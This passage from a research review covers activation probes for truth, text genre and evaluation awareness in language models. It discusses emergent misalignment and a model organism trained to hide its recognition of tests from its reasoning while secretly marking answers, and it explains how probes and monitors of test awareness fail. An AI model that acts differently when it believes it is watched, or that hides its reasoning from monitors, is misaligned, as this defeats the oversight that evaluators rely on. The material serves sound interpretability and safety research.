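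All of these tests become less informative if developers train models to pass them. Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of claims, with each document's claim stated in the prompt. Belief in new claims rose to 86% on the simple questions. They then rewarded the model for acting on a claim without naming the prompt as the source, with the reward also covering its chain of thought. Scores rose again on some held-out tests, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that these scores are harder to trust because the training targeted what the tests measure. Training a model not to mention being tested would make the count of unprompted remarks less reliable in the same way.

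## Probing for what the model represents as true

A truth probe uses a model's activations, rather than what it writes, to measure whether the model represents a statement as true. If the model has taken the Icelandic report for real news, the probe should give a high score to "Icelandic banks are closed this week". If the model has taken the report for a chapter of a novel, the score should perhaps be low. Whether the method works this way depends on whether the probe has learned to detect truth in the world, truth within the text, or how likely the words are.

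### Building the probe

The standard recipe comes from Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, who worked with Llama 2 models:

1. Write simple true and false statements on one topic with one template, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". Use facts the model almost certainly knows.
2. Run the model on each statement and record the activation at the full stop, in a middle layer.
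3. Fit a probe on 80% of the statements and check it on the rest.
4. Test the probe on other topics and sentence forms, such as Spanish vocabulary or negated statements.
5. Push activations along the probe's direction and see whether the model's verdicts change.

They chose the full stop by swapping activations, as Yamakoshi and colleagues did. The prompt ended with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", and they replaced some of its activations with those from a copy that said "Toronto". The model's answer moved towards "TRUE" when they swapped activations at the city's name, at the end of the statement, or at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. Of these, the end of the statement is the natural place to look for a judgement of the whole claim.

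They compared logistic regression with a simpler probe that needs no fitting. It takes the average activation of the true statements, μ⁺, and subtracts the average of the false ones, μ⁻:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

p(true) = σ(θ · x)

Here x is a new activation with the overall average subtracted, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The two probes classified statements about equally well, but their directions affected the model differently. Marks and Tegmark trained both probes on statements about cities and their negations, then added each direction to the 13-billion-parameter model's activations on false statements. The direction from averages closed 85% of the gap between the model's verdicts on false and true statements, and the one from logistic regression closed 33%. This is probably because logistic regression finds the direction that separates the training statements most cleanly,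 and that direction tilts away from any other property that overlaps with truth.

The probes worked well on new topics. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" correctly classified over 95% of the Spanish vocabulary statements.

Negated statements helped rule out likelihood as the explanation. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false. On negated vocabulary statements, truth and log-probability correlated at −0.89 in the largest model. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on unrelated text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word, and these did worse than chance where truth and likelihood conflicted. The evidence from interventions is less clear. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction for likely text computed from averages closed 70% of the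 gap for false statements, and Marks and Tegmark could not explain why. They also note that "true" can't be distinguished from "commonly believed" using simple, uncontroversial statements.

### Why a truth direction might exist

Sentences in pre-training data aren't labeled true or false, so it isn't obvious why a model should encode the difference. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. For example, the claim that the Earth is flat is more likely than usual to appear on a page that calls the moon landing a hoax. A model that tracks whether the text so far is accurate will therefore predict the next claim better.

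They built a toy version in which each training example contains two facts, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability ρ both answers are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that ignores reliability can give the correct second answer a probability of about ρ at best. One that infers from the first fact whether the example is reliable saves, on average,

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

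bits on the second answer, if there are many possible answers. That is a whole bit when half the examples are reliable and about 0.08 bits when 99% are. The small saving was enough. At 99%, a one-layer model memorised the facts within 1,000 training batches and began to separate true from false after about 7,500.

A simplified version of the model combines the answer it has memorised for "France" with the answer in the text. If the two match, they partly cancel and leave a short vector; otherwise the vector is longer. The model then rescales every vector to a standard length, which makes its next prediction sharper after a match and flatter after a mismatch.

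The results for Llama 3 8B fit the hypothesis. The correct answer to a question was 4.55 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. When Ravfogel and colleagues shifted the model's activations in the "true" direction, the correct answer generally became more probable, even after false sentences.

Ravfogel and colleagues have weaker evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text. In a set of 2,913 news articles, events labelled "certainly false" appeared in pairs about twice as often as chance would predict. But the label covers events that an article reports as not having happened, as in "The troops did not attack", which may be a true sentence. The clustering could mean only that some articles contain a lot of denials. They also call their mechanism one possibility among several.

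A truth probe may partly measure the model's judgement about the source. After a page of absurd claims about Iceland, an accurate sentence about the country's banks might get a lower score than it would alone. This effect would help researchers test whether the model has inferred that a page is satire, but it would make the probe less reliable as a lie detector.

### True in the world or true in the text

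A high score on a truth probe doesn't mean that the model takes a statement to be about the real world. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on five types of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, ethical judgements, and statements that are true in fiction, like "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one type worked well on the other four, so a probe trained on science should rate the Frodo sentence as true.

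Frodo's journey is also famous, so the result would look the same if the probe detected claims that people often make. Testing it on statements from an unpublished story would help to tell whether it does. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) instead retrains the probe with fictional statements counted as true and checks how stable its classifications are.

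Ying and colleagues also put true and false statements after the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". They labelled the true statements as lies, since the user had asked for false ones. With these labels, a probe for literal truth should have an AUROC near 0, and a probe for what the user expects should have one near 1. Probes trained on the ordinary statements scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither.

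The Icelandic report raises a slightly different problem, because the text itself supplies the claim. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) studies how an earlier sentence changes the score of a later one. One prompt presents "Four children are playing in some water" as a correct description of a picture, then presents "The children are wet" as correct too. The paper compares the second statement's score with its score when the first was absent, negated, or replaced by an unrelated statement or random characters.

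On school science questions, a logistic regression probe for Llama 2 7B gave statements an average probability of 0.50 of being true when there was no premise. The average rose to 0.78 after a premise that supported the statement and fell to 0.24 after one that contradicted it. The probe's training data contained no premises, so the probe was responding to claims in the text as well as to stored facts.

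The probe also responded to noise. Random characters moved its score 1.04 times as much as the real premise did, and unrelated premises moved it 0.90 times as much. Training the probe on examples that included premises reduced these ratios to 0.52 and 0.58. Anyone who sees the score change after the Icelandic report should therefore check how much an unrelated report of the same length changes it.

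Schouten and colleagues found signs that chat training also affects how much a model relies on what the prompt says about a premise. In the later layers of OLMo 7B, the instruction-tuned version was more sensitive than the base version to whether the prompt called a premise correct or incorrect. The base version seemed to rely more on its own representation of whether the premise was true.

### Opposite day and the chakra conversation

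A whole conversation can do more than a single premise. Lampinen and colleagues followed their truth probe for Gemma 3 27B, a chat model from Google, from one turn to the next. They summarised the probe's scores as a margin:

margin = Σ [score(question, factual answer) − score(question, false answer)]

The sum is over all the questions. The margin is positive when factual answers score higher and negative when they score lower.

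The researchers first told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two exchanges with reversed answers. The probe's margin on held-out science questions turned negative. The model's own answers reversed too, and its accuracy fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. The probe had apparently learned to detect the answer that the prompt called for, which is usually the factual one. The researchers therefore added opposite-day prompts to the training set and refitted the probe, so that it had to find a direction that stays the same when the expected answers reverse.

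The refitted probe still flipped in longer role-play conversations. In one, the assistant explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Afterwards, the margin for questions about chakras was negative, while the margin for general science questions had hardly changed. The model's answers followed the same pattern. It answered 95.0% of the general questions correctly but none of the chakra questions, down from 77.8% in an empty conversation. A conversation about whether the model is conscious had a similar effect on questions about consciousness. When two copies of a model argued opposite sides of that topic, the margin swung back and forth depending on which copy was speaking.

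Stories had much less effect. After the model had apparently written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the probe's readings on the story's subject barely moved. They moved somewhat more after a story about a language model becoming conscious. Lampinen and colleagues think that the change comes from the role the model is playing, and that an openly fictional frame weakens it. Although it rests on only two stories, this is the most encouraging result in the section for studying inferred situations, because similar content produced different readings depending on how the text presented it.

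The flips are hard to explain with the simplest co-occurrence account, in which the model tracks a single property, "this text is reliable". If that were so, a conversation full of false claims about chakras should also have lowered the margin for general science. It didn't, so for the co-occurrence account to hold, the model would have to track reliability topic by topic.

### Darwin and the aether

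Sturgeon, Africa and Black seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five generic characters, such as a Renaissance adviser. For each character, they wrote two sets of statements that are false today, one that the character would have believed ("The luminiferous aether transmits light waves") and one that the character would have rejected. If role-play changed what the model represents as true, the probe should rate the first set as closer to true during role-play.

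With a system prompt describing the character, the model answered all the questions about its identity in character. Fine-tuning on 300 in-character exchanges made its wider opinions more convincing as well, but hardly changed its scores for the character's false beliefs. On Sturgeon and colleagues' scale, where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones, these scores rose by 0.05, to 0.43. True statements the character would also have accepted scored 0.86. The model gave up the false beliefs easily, defending them 14.2% of the time under a one-line challenge.

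Prompting alone gave similar results. Scores for the character's beliefs fell less than scores for the matched falsehoods, and in Qwen 3 8B the difference was 0.033 on the same scale. On Llama, the persona prompt lowered the raw scores of every kind of statement, including plain facts, so someone looking only at those scores might have concluded that playing Darwin makes a model doubt statements in general.

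For comparison, they trained models to show *emergent misalignment*, a side effect of narrow training. A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, for example, begins to give harmful answers about unrelated subjects. In this test, 6% of Llama's answers to open-ended questions became misaligned. Scores for falsehoods that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible rose by 0.28, while scores for neutral statements barely changed. The model defended its false claims 56% of the time when challenged and used them in later reasoning 82% of the time.

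The figure of 0.28 means that these falsehoods moved a little over a quarter of the way from the average false statement to the average true one. The comparison with 0.05 is somewhat uneven, because 0.28 covers only the two categories out of thirteen that moved most, while 0.05 is an average over all the characters' beliefs. Many of the statements, such as "Adolf Hitler was a visionary leader", are also partly value judgements, unlike claims about cities or vocabulary, so a higher score could reflect approval as much as belief.

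Other results support the idea that emergent misalignment and persona fine-tuning differ. The original and retrained truth directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.58 after emergent misalignment, compared with about 0.97 after persona fine-tuning, where 1 means identical. Giving the character models as much training as the misaligned ones did not remove this difference. Sturgeon and colleagues hypothesize that fine-tuning on a character selects a role the model already contains, while emergent misalignment changes part of its view of the world. A more intensive form of character training, which also trains the model on its own introspection in character, fell between the two. It moved the characters' beliefs 0.20 further towards true than it moved the matched falsehoods.

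The model was also more likely to defend statements with higher probe scores. It defended about 7% of the statements that scored one standard deviation below average and 27% of those that scored one standard deviation above. The correlation is only 0.21, so a single statement's score is a poor guide to whether the model will defend it.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

In one study a conversation inverted the probe's readings, while in the other a character the model had fully adopted barely changed them. The experiments differed in at least six ways.

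| | Lampinen and colleagues | Sturgeon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
| What sets up the role | A conversation in which the assistant makes the claims | A prompt, examples or fine-tuning |
| Where they read the activation | At the answer, "Yes" or "No" | At the last token of a statement |
| Whose turn it is in | The assistant's | The user's |
| What the probe trained on | Chat questions, both ordinary and on opposite day | Plain statements without chat formatting |
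| What they tested | Claims about the topic of the conversation | Beliefs from the character's era |

Lampinen and colleagues got similar flips with and without opposite-day prompts in the probe's training set, so that choice doesn't explain them. A conversation that Gemma produced itself had the same effect as a replayed script, so it doesn't matter much who wrote the conversation. The choice of layer is also an unlikely cause, because the flips appeared in every layer where the probe worked at all, and the small protective effect in Llama persisted across its later layers. Model size would predict the opposite pattern. Within the Gemma family, the smallest model changed least and the larger ones flipped, so one would expect a bigger effect in a 70-billion-parameter model.

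It is harder to tell whether the results depend on whose turn contains the statements. Sturgeon and colleagues state that their results hardly change when they put the statements in the assistant's turn, but the appendix they cite gives no scores for the two turns. It reports a different check, on whether fine-tuning altered the probe. The swings in the argument between two copies suggest that the speaker matters.

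Where the probe reads the activation could matter for a related reason. At the word "Yes", the activation is part of the assistant's own answer, and the first opposite-day result shows that a probe there can pick up whether an answer suits the conversation. A statement in the user's turn does not commit the assistant to an answer. No experiment has compared the two positions under the same role-play, so this is a guess.

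The most likely explanation, also untested, is that the assistant in the chakra conversation had spent several turns asserting the claims that the questions asked about. Darwin's prompt gave his era, his style and the limits of his knowledge, but didn't mention the aether. If so, the two studies agree more than they seem to, because a role has a large effect on claims that the assistant has already made and little effect on claims that nobody has discussed. The small effect on undiscussed claims matches both results, since general facts stayed steady in Gemma and era beliefs stayed steady in Llama.

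A researcher could settle this by giving the same model the same statements about the aether in two conditions and applying the probe to each statement in both turns. Darwin would only introduce himself in one condition, and would spend several turns defending the aether in the other.

### Layers, tasks and instructions

Even without a role in the prompt, a truth direction found in one setting can fail in another. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) trained probes at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe for statements like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on new examples of the same kind. On negated versions its AUROC was close to 0, meaning it almost always scored false statements above true ones. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers. A high score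 on statements like those in the training set therefore isn't a good reason to pick a layer.

The probes' results also depended on how much computation it takes to evaluate a statement. The truth direction appeared early for simple facts and much later for arithmetic. Probes failed on tasks such as counting how many of five cities are in Germany. A probe trained on two cities scored 0.57 on the five-city version, while one trained on five cities scored 0.82.

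Adding the question "Is the following correct?" also changed the probe's direction. For simple facts, probes trained with and without the question pointed in almost unrelated directions, while probes trained with differently worded questions pointed in largely the same direction. The question sometimes helped, as when probes trained on one-step arithmetic scored 0.96 on simple facts without it and 1.0 with it. But any question changes the evidence the model has, so a researcher who wants to know how the model treats the report on its own should leave the question out.

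More capable models may have more consistent truth directions. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on ordinary statements and tested them on negated ones across six topics. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama 2 7B and succeeded on all six for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The test was lenient, since any AUROC above 0.5 counted as success. To check that the results depended on what the model had learned, they also trained probes on a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with random weights. Those probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model.

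Ying and colleagues argue that both sides of the debate about a universal truth direction are partly right. They found some directions that work for every type of statement and others that work for only one. A probe trained on one type picks up a mixture of both, so ordinary training data didn't reveal the general direction. They found it by training on all the types together, and the resulting probe performed well even on the "dishonest person" prompts.

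They also found a measure that explains when a probe transfers. It compares two probe directions, w_A and w_B, and gives more weight to the dimensions along which the test activations vary:

similarity = (w_A · Σw_B) / √[(w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B)]

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This similarity accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. It has limited practical use because finding w_B requires labelled examples from the new setting, and a researcher who has those can test the probe on them directly.

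A truth direction, like a genre direction, can predict well even if it steers the model poorly. When Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B along the general direction, the model became slightly worse at preferring correct answers to factual questions. Steering along most of the narrow directions made it slightly better.

### Rules for using a truth probe

These results suggest some rules for measuring how a model treats the Icelandic report:

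- Train the probe in several contexts, including plain statements, chat questions, opposite-day prompts and passages that contain premises. Hold back at least one context to test it.
- Use the same position and the same speaker's turn in training and testing, and sweep the layers. Sturgeon and colleagues found that their plain-text probe worked on chat-formatted statements at layer 56 of Llama but was at chance between layers 24 and 30.
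- Test general facts and claims about the report's subject separately. An average over both could hide a complete reversal on one of them.
- Include an unrelated report as a control, because any text before a statement can move its score.
- Report differences between statements in the same context instead of raw scores.

The last rule matters because context shifts all the scores together. The example below uses invented numbers. In each context, a researcher measures the average score of true general facts (T), the average score of false ones (F), and the scores of two statements about Iceland.

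| Text before the statement | T | F | "Icelandic banks are closed" | "Icelandic banks are open" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | −3.0 | −1.8 | 1.2 |
| An unrelated report | 1.6 | −4.4 | −3.2 | −0.2 |
| The report under a newspaper's name | 1.5 | −4.5 | 0.3 | −2.7 |
| The report as a chapter of a novel | 1.0 | −5.0 | −3.2 | −0.8 |

Rescaling each score s as (s − F) / (T − F) shows that the novel moves "closed" slightly towards true, from 0.20 with no text before it to 0.30, although its raw score falls from −1.8 to −3.2. The unrelated report leaves "closed" at 0.20. The newspaper version raises it to 0.80 and lowers "open" from 0.70 to 0.30.

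In this example, the probe's output reflects what the newspaper version reports about Iceland but is mostly unaffected by the novel. Both versions contain the same report, so the likelihood of the word "closed" probably doesn't explain the difference. If the novel had also raised "closed" to 0.80, the probe would be measuring what the passage asserts, whatever its source. The researcher would then need a probe trained directly to separate news from fiction.

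## Probing for the kind of text and the setting

To train a probe that separates news from fiction, a researcher needs two sets of texts that differ in that respect and as little as possible otherwise. The sets can be documents of known origin, such as wire reports and pages from novels, or the same text presented in two ways, such as the Icelandic report under a newspaper's name and as a page of a novel. As in Marks and Tegmark's simpler truth probe, the probe's direction is the difference between the two sets' average activations, and a new text's score is its position along that direction. The same method can separate satire from real reports, or tests from real use.

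The probe can learn a shortcut from either kind of set. With collected documents it may learn to detect dialogue, and with framed copies it may learn to detect the word "novel" earlier in the prompt. A good check is to train on framed copies and test on documents with no framing, then do the reverse. A probe that detects only one of these shortcuts should fail in at least one direction.

### Genre, register and invented content

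There is little evidence on genre probes. No published study appears to have tested whether probes can distinguish news from fiction, or satire from real reports, while controlling for vocabulary and layout.

The closest study is *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* by Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025). They trained simple classifiers on the activations of Mistral-7B, an open model, averaged over each passage. A chat version of the same model wrote the first set of passages, which were sorted into instructions, explanation, speech, narrative and code. The second set was the Corpus of Online Registers of English, a collection of web pages that they grouped into eight categories, including news reports, opinion and personal blogs. They scored the classifiers by macro F1, which combines the share of a category's texts that the classifier finds with the share of its labels for that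 category that are correct, and weights all categories equally. The best classifiers reached 0.98 on the first set and 0.71 on the second.

The 0.71 is the better guide to the Icelandic report, because telling news from opinion is closer to the real problem than telling speech from code. As a control, Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues ran the same classifiers on a copy of the model with random weights. The classifiers did worse, which shows that training taught the model something useful about the passages. But a trained model also encodes individual words better than a random one, so the probe might still mainly detect vocabulary. A word-count classifier would have tested this.

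Style is easy to decode. In *LITERARYBIGFIVE* (2026), probes separated high from low intensity on five dimensions of literary style, with AUROCs above 0.90. *It's How You Ask* (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B to separate wording associated with women from wording associated with men. Accuracy was already 96% at layer 1, before the model had done much processing, and peaked at 99% at layer 5. Accuracy for the gender of the name at the end of the message was at most 72%. A genre probe that does best in the first layers is therefore probably detecting word choice.

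Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, varied register while holding the word constant, using sentences in English, Hebrew and Russian that contain the same word literally ("a big fire in London") or as slang ("That movie was straight fire"). They passed Gemma-2-9B's activations at that word through a sparse autoencoder, a model that breaks an activation into a large number of features, most of which are zero for any given word. They then ranked the features by how much more often they were active in slang. Ten features at layer 20 were in the top 100 for all three languages. When the researchers shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, they never found more than seven shared features. Adding the shared features to the model's activations changed how formal its writing was, including in six other languages. No single feature detected slang well. One was right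 97% of the time when it was active, but it was active on only 24% of the slang.

Memorised books are another problem for fiction probes. Hicke and Mimno (2025), in *Looking for the Inner Music*, fine-tuned models to name the genre of single sentences from 30 novels in five genres. The best models were right over 70% of the time overall, but only about 50% of the time, or about 2.5 times chance, on novels they had not trained on. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3 8B could name the author of 42% of the excerpts. A news-against-fiction probe should therefore be tested on whole books and newspapers kept out of its training set, preferably ones published after the model's cutoff.

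Other work looks at whether events are plausible, which is related to whether they are fictional. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared sentences about probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable events, such as chilling a drink with ice, snow, fire or "yesterday". For each pair of categories, they computed the difference between the model's average activations. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions classified new sentences as well as or better than the sentences' probabilities did. The directions also worked on pairs with the same words in a different order, such as a teacher buying a laptop and a laptop buying a teacher. A month-long closure of every Icelandic bank is improbable but possible, as are most events in realistic novels, so such a probe would miss most fiction.

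Names may also be a clue. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) compared activations for real and invented names. The activations for "Nikola Tesla" pointed towards words such as "alternating", while those for an invented person pointed only towards pieces of the name. The paper calls the gap it measured between real and invented names only suggestive, because the names also differed in length.

*Structured but Silent* (2026) shows one way to add the missing control for surface cues. It trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to detect which capabilities a user's request calls for, then tested them on 220 requests with misleading surface cues. The probes were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for text-only classifiers. A similar test for genre could use a page of a novel written as a wire report and a real report written as a scene with dialogue.

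### The usual probe for a test

Researchers have studied evaluation awareness far more than genre, partly because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, follows the usual recipe:

1. Take 203 questions about whether a situation is a test or real use. Run the model on each question twice, once with the answer letter for "test" and once with the letter for "real use".
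2. At each layer, average the activations at the answer letter for each kind of answer. Subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length 1.
3. Run the model on 400 new prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half of them tests and half real requests. Measure how far each word's activation lies along the direction, and average over the words.
4. Calculate the AUROC at each layer and report the best one.

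An earlier study had reported that evaluation awareness grows steadily with model size. Manek ran the recipe on 11 models and also asked each model directly whether the same 400 prompts were tests. The table shows seven of the models. Chance is 0.5 in both columns.

| Model | Best probe AUROC | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.560 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.475 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.590 |
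| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.588 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.507 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.508 |

The Qwen scores rise and fall with size, and the Gemma scores only fall. Manek concludes that models often represent the difference between tests and real use better than they express it. The smallest Llama model is the most striking case. It had the highest probe score but answered with near-chance accuracy, and only 60% of its answers were in a usable form.

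Another explanation is that the probes detect layout, as Devbunova's standard probe did when it misclassified real requests in benchmark layout as tests. Its false alarm rate was above 94% at every layer reported, from 8 to 31, so choosing a different layer doesn't help. Layout seems to matter much more than tone. When Devbunova rewrote the requests in a formal academic style but left them as plain prose, the standard probe classified almost none of them as tests.

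Devbunova's second probe, trained on all four combinations of purpose and layout, made far fewer of these mistakes but still had a large gap. Devbunova ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, which test whether models refuse harmful requests, and neither probe classified any of them as a test. These prompts look like requests a malicious user might send, so the model may not have recognised them as tests either. Even so, a low score from such a probe is poor evidence that the model failed to notice a safety test.

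### Whether larger models rely less on layout

Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, suggest that this problem shrinks as models grow. They asked six small models to say whether a prompt was a test and to explain why, and had a larger model sort the explanations. Below 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned layout or artificial-looking details such as made-up websites. At around 12 billion, that share fell to about 60%, and another 35% or so of the reasons involved recognising a known benchmark or working out what the prompt was for.

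They also used integrated gradients to measure how much each word of a prompt contributed to the verdict. In Phi-3 Mini, 5% of the words accounted for about 70% of the signal, compared with about 45% in the larger Phi-3 Medium.

The trend is plausible, but a model's stated reasons may not be what drove its answer, and the word-by-word comparison covers only two models. The 300 prompts in that comparison were also written to contain layout cues or artificial details, so the comparison provides little evidence about subtler cues. None of these results come from testing a probe. A 12-billion-parameter model may take context into account while a probe trained on badly matched prompts still picks up layout, because layout separates the probe's training examples.

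### The same probe with different wording

Prompts can differ in wording as well as layout. Noël varied only the wording of the framings, putting 36 combinations of test and real-use framings around the same tasks. Each combination gives one direction per model, and Noël scored every direction on the same 400 prompts that Manek used. Noël then calculated the correlation between a model's score and the logarithm of its size across four Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

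Three of the 36 results use the same test framing, which tells the model that an oversight team is monitoring it:

- With a real-use framing about an agent partway through a job for a user, the correlation was +0.94.
- With one about answering requests from an application, it was −0.02.
- With one about a private, everyday chat, it was −0.82.

A researcher could therefore conclude that bigger models are more aware of tests, less aware, or neither, depending on one paragraph of the prompt. Of the 36 combinations, 21 gave positive correlations and 15 gave negative ones. The earlier study found that awareness rises with size and Manek's found the opposite, and both results fall within this range.

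With only four models, the signs of the correlations could be noise. To check, Noël split the scoring prompts into halves and fitted the trends separately on each half. After a correction for the smaller samples, the 36 trends from one half correlated at 0.87 with those from the other, so each framing produces its own trend reliably. The correlations also ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive in two other model families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2.

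The directions also differed between pairs of framings. Two directions from the same pair of framings but different task texts were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Two from different pairs of framings had a cosine of about 0.37, an angle of 68 degrees. Unrelated directions in such a large space would have a cosine near zero, so these directions do share something. But only 27% of the variation was common to all the framings. The rest was mostly specific to the wording of the test framing (40%) or the real-use framing (32%).

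### Why more test prompts don't help

Noël analyses these results with *generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in psychology for scores that depend on how they are measured. Suppose several examiners mark several essays by each pupil. A pupil's mark depends on the pupil, the examiner, the essay question, and combinations of these. An examiner who is strict with everybody lowers all the marks but doesn't change the ranking. An examiner who prefers one pupil's style to another's does change it, and reducing this effect takes more examiners, because having the same examiner mark more essays only measures the preference more precisely.

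Which of two models scores higher on a probe can depend on the framing. Suppose, with invented figures, that model A scores 0.70 with one framing and 0.60 with another, while model B scores 0.60 and 0.72. Thousands more scoring prompts would make these four scores more precise but would not show which model is more aware of tests.

The theory splits the variance of the scores into a part for each source. In Noël's main analysis, differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance. The reliability of a ranking of models is

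Eρ² = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘ_f / k + σ²ₘ_i / n + σ²_r / kn)

Here σ²ₘ is the variance between models, σ²ₘ_f is the variance from models responding differently to different framings, σ²ₘ_i is the variance from models responding differently to different batches of scoring prompts, and σ²_r is the remaining variance. There are k framing pairs and n batches. A value of 1 means that a repeat with new framings and prompts would rank the models the same way, and researchers conventionally want at least 0.80.

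The coefficients that Noël reports imply rough sizes for these terms. If the variance between models is 1, the other three are about 47, 3.5 and 4.5. Putting them into the formula gives:

| Framing pairs | Batches of scoring prompts | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.66 |

With one framing pair, adding prompts can't raise reliability above about 0.02. Noël's estimate that nine pairs are enough assumes that models differ as much as their published scores suggest, which the main analysis doesn't support. The published scores of the four Qwen models span 0.102, but their scores averaged over all 36 framing pairs span only 0.023. For OLMo-2, where Noël measured the differences between models instead of assuming them, the estimate was ten pairs. A stricter calculation that treats test framings and real-use framings as separate sources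 of error gave a requirement of 56 test framings. These estimates are all rough because each rests on a handful of models.

These figures describe how well a probe compares models. Finding out what one model inferred from the Icelandic report means comparing prompts instead, so the prompts take the place of the pupils. No published study appears to have done this analysis. It would follow the same steps, scoring a set of prompts with directions from many framings and checking whether the directions rank the prompts alike.

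### What a meaningless direction scores

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance for a single fixed direction, but the usual method picks the best layer out of dozens and often ignores the direction's sign, so some layer will look good by luck. To measure this effect, Noël kept the method and the training pairs but randomly flipped which member of each pair was labeled as the test. The resulting direction can distinguish tests only by luck.

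The scores of these scrambled directions were 70% to 116% as far from chance (0.5) as the published scores. For Qwen 2.5 7B, Manek's 0.690 is 0.190 above chance, while scrambled directions averaged 0.203 or 0.220 above chance, depending on how the prompts were formatted. Manek's released code contains both formats but doesn't record which one produced the published figures. One of the four Qwen models beat the scrambled directions by two standard deviations with one format, and two different models did with the other, so no model did with both.

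A scrambled direction does so well because the two halves of the scoring set differ in many ways, and a random direction will pick up some of them. Word counts alone separate these prompts almost perfectly. A high score on this set is therefore weak evidence that a model is aware of tests, though the model may still be aware of them.

Small technical choices also affect the results. Noël listed 12 ways of carrying out the recipe that all fit its published descriptions but differ in, for example, which layers they include, which words they average over and whether they cut long prompts. The choice among these 12 accounted for 27.5% of the variance in an analysis that included it, more than any other single source. At one stage of the project, a different line-ending character in a file reversed the sign of a main result.

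### A model that marks its own recognition

All these studies label prompts by where they came from, not by whether the model recognised them as tests. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) built a model that provides that second label. A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a property so that they can study it.

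Researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that put a section sign (§) in their answers whenever they believe someone is testing them. They then trained it to stop mentioning tests in its reasoning while still adding the sign. When the system prompt identified it as one of these models, it added the sign to 99.7% of answers on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and to 14.8% of answers to real user chats. Telling it that the prompt was not a test cut the rate below 1% on every dataset, so the sign depends on more than question layout.

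Donnelly and colleagues built ten probes on the original model and tested whether the probes could predict the sign from the organism's activations before the sign appeared. The best probe, trained on reasoning that did or didn't mention a test, had a median AUROC of 0.661. Probes built by contrasting test and real-use prompts had medians of 0.45 to 0.56. The table compares the best probe with one of these contrast probes, from Hua and colleagues.

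| Prompts | Trained on reasoning | Contrasting prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Real user chats (WildChat) | 0.794 | 0.477 |
| Reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 0.850 | 0.931 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.494 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.443 |

The high scores on BBH are misleading because its prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. Without BBH, the best probe's median would be 0.527, close to guessing, although the probe did well on real chats.

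The probe from Hua and colleagues predicted the sign poorly but controlled it well. Pushing the activations towards "test" across six layers raised its rate on real chats from 14.8% to 37.5%, and pushing them towards "real use" lowered it to 0.9%. The genre and emotion probes of Bigelow and colleagues predicted well but steered poorly at a single layer. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that a probe's readings are right, and they need to be tested separately.

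The result may understate how well probes work. Fine-tuning could have changed how the organism represents tests, so directions from the original model might not fit it. The sign also follows exam-like cues much more closely than cues about an evaluator's intent, and it appeared on only 5% of prompts from HarmBench. It is a good label for one kind of recognition in one model. Still, this is the only one of these studies that checks probes against a label for each prompt, and the probes mostly failed.

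### A design that would hold up

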